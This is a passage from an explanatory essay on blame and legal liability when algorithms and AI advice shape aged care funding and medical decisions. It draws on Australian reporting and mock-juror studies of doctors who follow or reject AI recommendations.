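Australia's dispute over its aged care tool is largely about whether wrong funding levels come from the assessors' answers or from the algorithm that processes them. Early in 2026, after The Guardian reported complaints about the results, a department spokesperson said that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input" and relies on assessors documenting their advice first. The Medical Republic took this to mean that a wrong result is the assessor's fault, which the department had not said explicitly. The outlet asked the department whether it meant this, but had no reply by its deadline.

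The aged care minister, Sam Rae, said almost the same thing in parliament on 9 February (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). He added that the tool makes decisions accurate and consistent, and that the department monitors the algorithm and intends to refine it regularly.

The department has a point, because the same answers always produce the same level. If two people with identical needs get different levels, an assessor must have recorded something differently. Wrong answers are probably common too, but the department shares the blame for those because it didn't check every assessor's qualifications.

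Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, replied that an assessor's input might be right and the output "entirely wrong". Lynda Henderson, who sat on the working group that helped shape the original tool, agrees. In *Senate Speech*, Scarr quotes her as blaming the "absolutely ridiculously simplistic scoring algorithm" rather than the questions. She helped with the questions, so she has some reason to defend them. But Hindustan Times points out that each of the tool's 11 clinical tests has its own error rate and that these errors compound when the tool combines the tests, so a careful assessor could still get a wrong result.

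Egan also reports figures from Flexi Care, a home care provider in Queensland. Its general manager said that 37 per cent of its requests to raise a client's level had failed, compared with virtually none before November 2025. Assessors' mistakes on the forms are unlikely to explain such a sudden change. But the figures don't prove that the new levels are wrong. The old system may have approved too much, as the department believes, and providers earn more from higher levels.

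Nobody can say how many of the errors come from the assessors' answers and how many from the algorithm, partly because the department did not have independent clinicians check the results. Senator David Pocock criticised this failing at a hearing, BD Times reported. The government has since set aside A$18.1 million to review and refine the algorithm, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA to spend $18m on review of controversial assessment algorithm*, which suggests that careless assessors do not account for all the errors.

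Maria, who assessed Edith, can be to blame for a low level even though she can't override it. If she recorded, without asking, that Edith showers alone, she controlled that answer and could have known it was false. If her answers were right, the responsibility lies with the people who chose the weights and removed the override. HelloCare (2026) reports that assessors who spoke to the press, including one who resigned in protest, compared the process to "Russian roulette". If assessors can't predict which level their answers will produce, they lack knowledge of the result as well as control over it.

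### How mock jurors judge doctors who reject AI advice

A practitioner deciding whether to follow a score may care more about what a court would do than about whether she deserves blame. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, studied this by surveying a representative sample of American adults, 1,356 of whom passed the checks. Each read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system that her hospital routinely used recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times as much, and her doctor either accepted or rejected the recommendation. In every version, the treatment harmed her. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the decision.

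Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts and don't use juries in such cases. A higher rating means less risk of liability:

| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
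|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| High dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| High dose, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In 2020, a doctor who followed the AI's advice was rated 1.22 points higher than one who gave the same dose against its advice, whichever dose it was. Giving the standard dose raised the rating by only 0.68 points. By 2023, the two effects among Americans had shrunk to 0.42 and 0.29 points. The question's wording had changed slightly, and people's opinion of AI may have changed too.

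When the AI recommended the high dose, a doctor who rejected it and gave the standard dose did no better than one who followed it, and in 2020 did slightly worse. Legal scholars had expected standard care to be safest for doctors, whatever the AI advised. Tacconelli and colleagues call following and rejecting the advice equivalent in all three of their groups, but their test ruled out only differences of half a standard deviation or more.

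Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,300 people to decide for or against a radiologist who had missed something on a scan. In one of the two cases, the radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. When the description of the case didn't mention AI, 56 per cent sided with the patient. When an AI had also missed the bleed, 50 per cent did, a difference that could be due to chance. When the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had not, nearly three-quarters sided with the patient.

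Some participants learned how often a scan that the AI calls clear is in fact abnormal. When the AI had also missed the bleed, a third of them sided with the patient against the radiologist, compared with half of those who had not learned this. Bernstein thinks that without such information, people tend to imagine that AI "gets everything perfect".

### What a defensive practitioner would do

In each experiment, jurors judged the doctor who rejected correct advice more harshly than the one who followed wrong advice or shared the AI's mistake. A radiologist who wants to avoid being sued therefore has a reason to agree with the AI. Suppose the AI flags 100 scans that look clear to her, and five of those patients have a bleed. She trusts her own reading, and all five sue. If jurors decide as they did in the experiment, she will lose nearly four of the cases, compared with about three if there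 had been no AI.

If she orders more tests for all 100 patients, she finds the five bleeds and nobody sues, but 95 patients get tests they didn't need. That may well be worthwhile for a brain bleed. She would have the same incentive, though, if only one flagged scan in a thousand showed a real bleed, because the patients and whoever pays for their care bear the cost of the extra tests.

A radiologist can reduce the legal risk of disagreeing with an AI by reading the scan before she sees its output. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 experiment in which 282 mock jurors considered the same kind of missed bleed. Nearly 75 per cent found that the radiologist had failed in her duty to the patient when she had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53 per cent when she had read it both before and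 after. The lower figure is close to the earlier one for a radiologist without AI. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether a second reading would help her if the AI had missed the bleed as well.

The patient in that experiment suffered the same brain damage either way. A second reading protects the next patient only if the radiologist is willing to change her mind, and the veterinary radiologists who judged first seldom changed theirs. A second reading also takes time, which Ruth has and Martin doesn't, so the best legal protection is available only to her. The experiments have little relevance to Priya, because she has no advice to accept or reject.

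### Real cases

Court judgments are scarce. Tacconelli and colleagues say there are not yet enough negligence cases involving medical AI to study, and Penn State points out that most malpractice claims settle out of court or take years. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, who reports that NHS Resolution, the body that handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims in which AI may have been a factor. The GMC has also received referrals about doctors' misuse of AI. When doctors accept or reject a recommendation, Sokol advises them to record a reason other than the fact that the system produced it.

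Until courts develop new rules, they will probably apply existing ones. *The future of artificial intelligence in medicine* explains that Canadian courts compare a doctor with a reasonable and prudent physician in similar circumstances, including the setting and the resources available. This standard could help Martin if the court compares him with another doctor with 240 cases a day, but not if it thinks a prudent doctor would have refused to work that way.

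Under the *Bolam* test, English courts judge a doctor by whether a responsible body of professionals would have acted the same way, according to Browne Jacobson's *Damned if they do, damned if they don't*. If every reviewer in the industry signs after two minutes, Martin could argue that he only did what his profession accepts. But since a 1997 ruling, English judges have been able to reject a common practice that has no logical basis, and signing a medical opinion on an unread file would be hard to defend.
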